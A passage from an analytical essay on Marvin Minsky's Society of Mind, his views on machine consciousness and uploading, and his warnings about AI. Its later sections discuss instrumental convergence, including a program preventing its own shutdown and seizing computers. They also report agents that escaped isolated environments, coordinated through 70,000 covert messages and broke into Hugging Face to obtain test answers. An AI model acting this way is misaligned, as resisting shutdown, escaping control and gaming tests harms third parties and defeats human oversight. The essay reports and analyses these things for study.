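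None of the levels is in charge of the rest. Minsky accepted that such a complex system needs ways to manage itself, but thought that a single mistake could ruin everything if all control were in one place. In *Chapter §9. The Self*, another 2005 draft, he argued that people have several models of themselves, each for different purposes. The feeling of being one self who decides would then come from one of these models and would not be evidence of a central controller.

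### EM-ONE

*EM-ONE* (Singh, 2005) described the first program built on this design. The program directed two simulated one-armed robots, Green and Pink, in a world of sticks and boards with realistic physics. Its knowledge of the world consisted of short stories. In one, Green grasps a stick that Pink is holding, and Pink concludes that Green wants it and lets go. The program's critics looked for stories that resembled the present situation and used them to suggest actions or explanations. Above them, "metacritics" decided whether the program should act, deliberate or reflect.

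Singh tested the program on a single episode in which Green wants to finish a partly built table. A reactive critic proposes attaching another leg. Deliberative critics generate possible consequences, including one in which Pink takes the leg off, and the program keeps those that attract the fewest objections. Green tries to attach the leg but fails because there is no room for it under the board. A reflective critic then searches the record of Green's reasoning and finds that Green ignored a relevant story, about a stick that has to fit beneath a board. The critic changes the program so that later predictions will use that story.

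Green calls for help. Pink has not been watching, and sees only Green holding a stick beside an unfinished table. Green could be building the table or taking it apart. Both explain the scene equally well, and by chance the program picks the wrong one, so Pink starts to remove a leg. Green says "No!" and tries again to attach the stick as a table leg while Pink watches. Pink now infers the right goal and lifts the board, and Green puts the leg in.

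Singh built much of this in by hand. He divided the episode into ten scenes, gave each its own network of critics, entered each starting state himself and passed the chosen actions to the simulator. The critics and stories were made for this episode, although many of the critics worked in more than one scene. The library already held the story that explained Green's failure, and another in which Pink lifts the board while Green attaches the stick. Green therefore retrieved the right lessons at the right moments but did not discover any. Singh implemented only the lowest three of his six levels. He listed but never built a critic that would recognise when an action had succeeded but could easily have ended in disaster, which is roughly what Joan realises about her sprint.

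Singh acknowledged all this in the thesis and aimed only to show that the design was workable. He proposed a better test but left it for future work. It would switch off the reflective level, then the deliberative one, and measure how much worse the robots did on the same problem. Without that test, EM-ONE is good evidence that someone can program critics to inspect other critics, but hardly any evidence that such critics help a machine with problems its programmer has not foreseen. Minsky later said that he had not found money for a fuller version, which he hoped would take five or six years.

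### Is anything missing from a machine?

Minsky believed that a machine with enough of these processes would understand things and be conscious. His argument has four premises.

1. A mind is what a brain does. In *Minds Are Simply What Brains Do*, he wrote that we often care only about how each agent changes state when other agents act on it, and much less about what the states are in themselves.
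2. "Consciousness" is a suitcase word, as Minsky called it in *Consciousness Is a Big Suitcase*. It packs together many processes, including short-term memory, high-level descriptions and models of oneself, which need separate explanations.
3. To understand something is to represent it in several connected ways, so that when one way fails you can try another. Someone who has learned a formula by rote has only one way, and gets stuck.
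4. Machines lack many of these abilities, but no single ingredient is missing that only a living thing could have.

He put the last two premises most forcefully in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994). A typical program of the time relied on one representation and broke down when that representation failed, and Minsky thought this justified the complaint that computers don't understand what they are doing. Existing machines, he argued, were missing "dozens or hundreds" of the ingredients of thought. If you saw one get unstuck by trying another approach, he wrote, "you'd certainly think it was conscious". That prediction was too confident, because the reasoning models of the 2020s often do try another approach, and many people who have watched them do it are not convinced that they are conscious.

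Minsky had no patience with philosophers who wrote books to prove that machines can never feel or understand. He said that every such proof assumed what it set out to prove, namely "some magical spark that has no detectable properties". He did not name the philosophers, but his charge can be tested against two of the best-known arguments in this area.

John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, published the first of these in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagined himself locked in a room with Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to pass back answers as good as a native speaker's. But he understands no Chinese, and the symbols are only shapes to him. Since he does everything a computer does when it runs a program, Searle concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding. He accepted that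 machines can think, because he considered the brain a biological machine, and he held that anything with the same causal powers would think too.

Minsky's theory suggests the reply that the man is only one part of the room, and nobody expects Builder's switches to understand towers. Searle answered replies of this kind by saying that he could memorise the rule book, do all the work in his head, and still not understand a word. This assumes that if anything in a man's head understands Chinese, the man must know about it. Minsky denied that, since his agencies use one another without understanding one another. Minsky's charge is fair on this step, though Searle's assumption has nothing to do with a magical spark.

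Searle's argument is stronger against the third premise. If one representation is a set of meaningless shapes, then connecting it to five others gives the man more shapes to look up. Minsky held that a thing's meaning for us lies in how we have connected it to everything else we know. Searle denies that connections between symbols could ever amount to meaning, so this time Minsky assumes the disputed point.

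The Australian philosopher David Chalmers could accept nearly everything Minsky said about mechanisms. In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995), he distinguished the "easy" problems of consciousness from the hard one. The easy problems include explaining how a system directs its attention, reports on its own states or controls its behaviour. They are easy only by comparison, but once the mechanism that does the job is found, nothing is left to explain. The hard problem is why doing these jobs comes with experience, for instance why seeing red feels like anything at all. The processes Minsky identified within the suitcase word "consciousness" all belong to the easy problems. Chalmers can agree that the word covers many things and still say that Minsky left one of them, experience, unexplained.

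The charge that he assumes a spark machines lack does not fit Chalmers, who argued in the same paper that a silicon system organised in the same fine detail as a conscious brain would have the same experiences. The charge is stronger against his later argument from zombies, imaginary creatures that are physically identical to people but experience nothing. A zombie would complain of toothache just as we do, so nobody else could detect what it lacks. The argument requires zombies to be coherently conceivable, which someone who thinks that experience consists of what the brain does will not accept. But the hard problem remains a question even for people who reject the idea of zombies.

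Minsky came closest to an answer when he explained why consciousness seems so puzzling. According to the *Glossary and Bibliography* of his 1986 book, consciousness never represents the present moment, only a little of the recent past, and each attempt to examine those memories distorts them. That could well explain why people report a mystery. But to show that they are wrong, he would have to prove that nothing matters about a mental state except what it does, and he assumed this instead of arguing for it.

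He is therefore more convincing about understanding, which people mostly judge by what someone can do, than about feeling. Minsky (2005), in *Chapter III. From Pain to Suffering*, described suffering as a cascade in which persistent pain disrupts one resource after another until the person can hardly think about anything else. This explains well why somebody with a toothache can't concentrate on her work, but it does not explain why the tooth hurts.

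## Machines that outgrow people: Minsky's hopes, warnings and followers

Minsky thought that no single ingredient separated machines from people, so he had no reason to expect progress to end at the human level. In a September 1966 *Scientific American* article on artificial intelligence, he accepted that people could reasonably doubt whether machines would ever be intelligent, but he called it unreasonable to think that machines would become nearly as intelligent as people and then stop. He left open whether people could keep control of such machines, or would want to.

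I. J. Good, a British statistician, had argued a year earlier that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Minsky made the weaker claim that human ability is not a natural limit. Chess supports him, since programs caught up with the best players in the 1990s and kept improving until no grandmaster had a realistic chance against them. He gave no date, which makes the claim easier to defend, because his early forecasts turned out badly.

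### Will robots inherit the earth?

Minsky explained in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994) why he welcomed all this. He began by saying that the average human lifespan had risen from about 22 years in ancient Rome to about 75, but that the longest lives still ended near 115. That limit was slightly low, since Jeanne Calment of France was already 119. She died at 122, which is still the record. Natural selection favours genes that help animals reproduce early and does little for a body whose children have grown up. The body also has no catalogue of which cells belong where, so damage accumulates. Minsky concluded that curing diseases one at a time would never be enough.

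He thought that learning had a limit too. Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research had reviewed many memory experiments, in which nobody learned more than about two bits per second for long. At that rate, twelve hours a day for 100 years comes to about 3.15 billion bits, so Minsky's "three billion" is right, and a compact disc could hold it. But the experiments tested memory for things like words, pictures and short pieces of music. Minsky admitted that nobody had good figures for skills such as painting or skiing, and guessed that the same limit applied. His own estimate of a hundred trillion synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, works out to more than 30,000 for every remembered bit. Either the brain stores memories very wastefully or the tests miss most of what it stores, and in the second case a copy would need far more storage than he supposed.

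Minsky's solution was to copy the brain. A brain works even though its cells are unreliable, so each part must tolerate most of the variation in the smaller parts it depends on. Minsky inferred that a copy need only reproduce the effects that the parts have on each other. He expected people to attach accessories to the brain first, perhaps through millions of electrodes in the bundle of nerves that joins its two halves, and eventually to replace all of it. The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't establish which details a copy can leave out. Biologists published the wiring of a worm with 302 nerve cells in 1986, and for decades afterwards nobody could reproduce the worm's behaviour from the wiring alone.

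Minsky said that swapping your brain for someone else's would not preserve you, because you would lose "the knowledge and the processes that constitute your identity". By that test, a perfect copy with all your knowledge is you. But suppose a clinic scans a woman and builds her copy, and she survives the scan in perfect health. Two people now remember her childhood, and they cannot both be the one person who walked in. If the doctor then offers to kill her painlessly, she may not be comforted that her copy will live on.

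The British philosopher Derek Parfit discussed cases like this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He concluded that identity matters less than we think, and that we should care about whether somebody carries on our memories and plans. This suits Minsky's theory, in which the single self is only one of the models a mind makes of itself. Anyone who rejects Parfit's answer will think the woman has gained a sort of twin and is about to die. Replacing her brain a little at a time avoids creating a second woman, but it leaves open whether she is still there at the end.

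To build the copy, Minsky relied on factories that place individual atoms, an idea developed by K. Eric Drexler, whose doctoral work at MIT Minsky supervised. A million machines, each placing a thousand parts a second, could assemble a trillion parts in about 17 minutes. With one part for each of the hundred trillion synapses in Minsky's estimate, a brain would take about 28 hours. The machines could also copy themselves. If each did so every week, one machine would become more than a billion after 30 weeks.

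The hard part is building the first one. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, objected that a machine's "fingers" would be too fat to work among atoms and that the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers, and that living cells already build complicated molecules with molecular machinery. Cells show that something similar is possible, but more than thirty years after Minsky's essay, nobody has built the general-purpose factory he expected "in the decades to come".

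This is a bigger setback for people who hope to live forever than for their mind-children. Large language models run on conventionally etched chips and learned from human writing rather than from a copied brain. Minsky expected mind-children to think a million times faster than we do. His arithmetic is right again, since half a minute would then feel like 347 days and an hour like 114 years. But he based the figure on how much faster chips are than brain cells, and faster parts speed up thinking only if a thought doesn't take many more steps. Language models write much faster than people, but nowhere near a million times faster.

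Minsky answered the question in his title with "Yes, but they will be our children." He took the term "mind-children" from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, who had published a book called *Mind Children* in 1988. The word "children" makes the answer sound reassuring. People are usually glad that their children will outlive them, partly because they expect the children to care about some of the same things. But a machine could descend from human engineering and care about none of them. Minsky saw part of this problem, because he wrote that our job was to keep evolution's work from ending in "meaningless waste". He asked, without answering, how many mind-children we should make, what they should know and who should decide.

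Minsky also moved between two futures without saying so. In one, people replace their worn-out parts and live on as machines. In the other, they build new beings that inherit the earth. He thought it made little sense to talk of "us" and "them", a view that is easier for people to accept if they are the ones being upgraded.

While planning the essay, Minsky tried its ideas on several audiences. At least three quarters of the listeners seemed to feel that human lives were already too long. They asked whether five hundred years wouldn't be boring, and what they would do once their friends had died. His scientist friends said they had enough problems to fill many centuries. Minsky found the first reaction worrying and wondered whether people with so little to lose might be dangerous. He didn't report how many people he asked or how he worded his questions, and someone can dread living to 500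 without thinking that 75 is too long. Still, these informal polls suggest that the audiences did not share his main premise, that a short life is a defect to repair.

### Three risks

Ten years earlier Minsky had been more worried about the machines. In 1981 the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge published *True Names*, a story about hackers in a simulated world, and Minsky wrote an afterword for it in 1984. One version, *"Society of Mind" version of epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel, "True Names"* (1984), predicts that people will stop writing programs in detail and will instead express their intentions, leaving "intention-understanding programs" to write the code. A lot of programming now works like this. Minsky thought this approach brought "some very serious risks".

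One danger is that we leave the choice of means to a servant. The more methods it may use, the more ways it can misinterpret the goal, and we may not notice until it is too late. Minsky's examples were the Sorcerer's Apprentice and *The Monkey's Paw*, a story in which a couple wish for money and receive it as compensation for their son's death. The MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener had already used both tales to make the same point about machines by the 1960s.

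The risk of self-deception draws more on Minsky's own theory. He didn't believe that the mind has a central self with clear and consistent wishes. People assume such a self when they say they know what they want but can't quite express it. If a man wants both a promotion and more evenings at home, and a machine asks him what he *really* wants, he may name whichever wish is stronger that day. Better communication won't help much if his wishes conflict.

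Minsky called the last risk the "ultimate" one. He thought "greedy, lazy" people would be tempted to build goal-seeking programs that make themselves more and more powerful, partly because this would spare people the effort of deciding what they want. Then it would take only "the slightest accident of careless design" for the machines to put their own goals first. He didn't explain how the accident would happen, and all his examples came from fiction, including Jack Williamson's robots that protect people from themselves, and HAL, the computer in *2001*.

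### From a theorem to the whole planet

The best-known explanation depends on subgoals. Suppose a program's only goal is to prove a theorem, and it has a 60 per cent chance of succeeding on its own computer and a 61 per cent chance with every computer on Earth. If it counts nothing except the proof, taking over the other computers becomes a subgoal, regardless of the effect on the people using them. Being switched off would reduce the chance to zero, so preventing that becomes a subgoal too. A program could act this way without malice or love of power if it were able to find such plans and its goal left out everything else we value.

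Minsky seems to have made this argument, but mostly in conversation. Drexler recalled him making it in about 1990, using the example of a machine whose only purpose was to play chess. In their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig report his suggestion that a program designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis might take over all the Earth's resources to build more powerful computers. The chess story depends on Drexler's memory alone, and the Riemann example is second-hand, though from careful writers. Minsky wrote the afterword himself, but it does not include the step from a harmless goal to taking resources.

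The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof. He said on his website that he had found it "working with Claude", the company's language model, as quoted in Yates's *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (2026). The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof-checkers, Kai Williams reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Alpöge guided the search himself and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

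AI helped to prove the hypothesis without needing a planet's worth of computers, and this shows that a system can be very good at mathematics without harming everyone in pursuit of a theorem. It doesn't refute the thought experiment, because Claude was working with a mathematician and was not a program with one goal and a free choice of means. Such a program could also find uses for more computers after finishing, such as checking the proof again.

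A more ordinary task gives better evidence for the danger. Ananthaswamy (2026), in *Minsky's Society of Mind & The OpenAI — Hugging Face Hack*, describes how AI agents at OpenAI reportedly got out of their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found that about 1,200 AI agents that should have had no contact with each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face believed that they wanted to steal the solutions to a test. If so, they broke into another company's systems in pursuit of a harmless goal. The agents may have learned in training that shortcuts are rewarded, without working out that access is useful for almost any goal, but the effect on Hugging Face was the same either way.

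### Who took up the warning

Minsky's ideas about the future circulated among a small group of people who read each other's work, and he can easily be given too much credit. He borrowed the term "mind-children" from Moravec. He wrote the foreword to Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), then relied on Drexler's factories in his own 1994 essay. Vinge, who popularised the word "singularity" for the moment when machines overtake us, credited Good with the idea of an intelligence explosion. Ray Kurzweil studied under Minsky at MIT and called him a mentor, but he based his forecasts mainly on the exponential growth of computing, an argument Minsky did not make in the 1994 essay.

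The link to later work on AI safety is even weaker. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of that field's founders, has said that a collection of Vinge's stories showed him what to do with his life. This is evidence that Vinge influenced him, but not that Minsky's afterword did. The Riemann example itself clearly survived, because the philosopher Nick Bostrom used it in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a version where the program converts the solar system into computing material.

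Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, published the general argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He began with a chess-playing robot that resists being turned off and breaks into other machines. The example closely resembles Drexler's recollection, but chess is such an obvious choice that two people could easily have made it independently. In 2012 Bostrom called the idea "instrumental convergence", meaning that very different final goals lead to many of the same subgoals.

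Alexander Turner and colleagues turned part of Minsky's example into mathematics in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Suppose a machine can end up in one of four states, one of which is being switched off, and each state is given a random value by the same method. In three cases out of four, the best state will be one in which the machine is still on, so it usually does better by staying on. Turner and colleagues proved more general results for environments with suitable symmetries. But the theorems apply to machines that choose perfectly, under goals drawn from a very wide range. Engineers don't choose goals at random, and training doesn't produce perfect choosers, so the theorems support the logic of Minsky's example better than they predict what any particular system will do.

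### Societies of AI agents

All these arguments assume one machine with one goal, an assumption that fits poorly with *The Society of Mind*. Several writers in 2026 expected something more like a society. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, called the idea of a single mind improving itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong" in its most basic assumption. In September, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggested in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute, that artificial general intelligence may arrive through "societies of agents" that can do more together than any one model. Neely (2026), in *Agent networks*, quotes their view that the intelligence of such networks will lie in the "rules, procedures, precedents, and feedback mechanisms" that connect the members.

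That is close to what Minsky said about Builder, except that the members here include people and complete language models. Ananthaswamy also opens with Minsky, but says he is not equating Minsky's theory with what a group of AI agents does. He makes a better comparison with termites a few millimetres long that build nests six or seven metres high. This supports his point that a group can do things its members can't, but nobody has shown that the break-in at Hugging Face needed hundreds of AI agents rather than one agent making enough attempts.

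A society of AI agents would not remove Minsky's third risk, since a group can also pursue a goal that nobody intended, and it would make responsibility harder to assign. Neely, who advises companies on AI, argues that a regulator cannot inspect a group that keeps re-forming itself, but can ask who designed the system that coordinates it and what that system is allowed to do.

### Who should be in charge?

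Some people now go further than Minsky and say that humanity should make way. According to Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, the writer Dan Faggella holds that we have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside. Shapiro once agreed with this view but has since rejected it. Journalists call such people AI successionists. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the label leaves out a larger group, who also expect "posthumans" to replace our species but want them to be transformed versions of ourselves. Both groups can find support in Minsky's essay, because he never chose between upgrading people and building their successors.

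Others expect people to survive but to give up control to a benevolent AI, which critics call "handoverism". In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes someone at a large AI company who told her that he did not prefer this outcome but saw no other option once superintelligence existed. She objects that even the optimistic versions leave people little room to decide their own future. Connor Williams (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that Teslo personally estimated support for handover at 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had just denied that he or the company supports handover, but Williams thinks the company's own writings suggest otherwise.

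On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman gave human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. If superintelligence could only come at the cost of that control, they wrote, they would choose to go without it. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and that a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

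Minsky's 1966 remark is compatible with this proposal. He said that machines would not stop near the human level on their own, and Altman and Brockman want to pause their progress. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, doubts that any such middle way is stable. He writes that he knows of only one plan that avoids handover and isn't at least as bad, which is not to build superintelligent AI in the first place.
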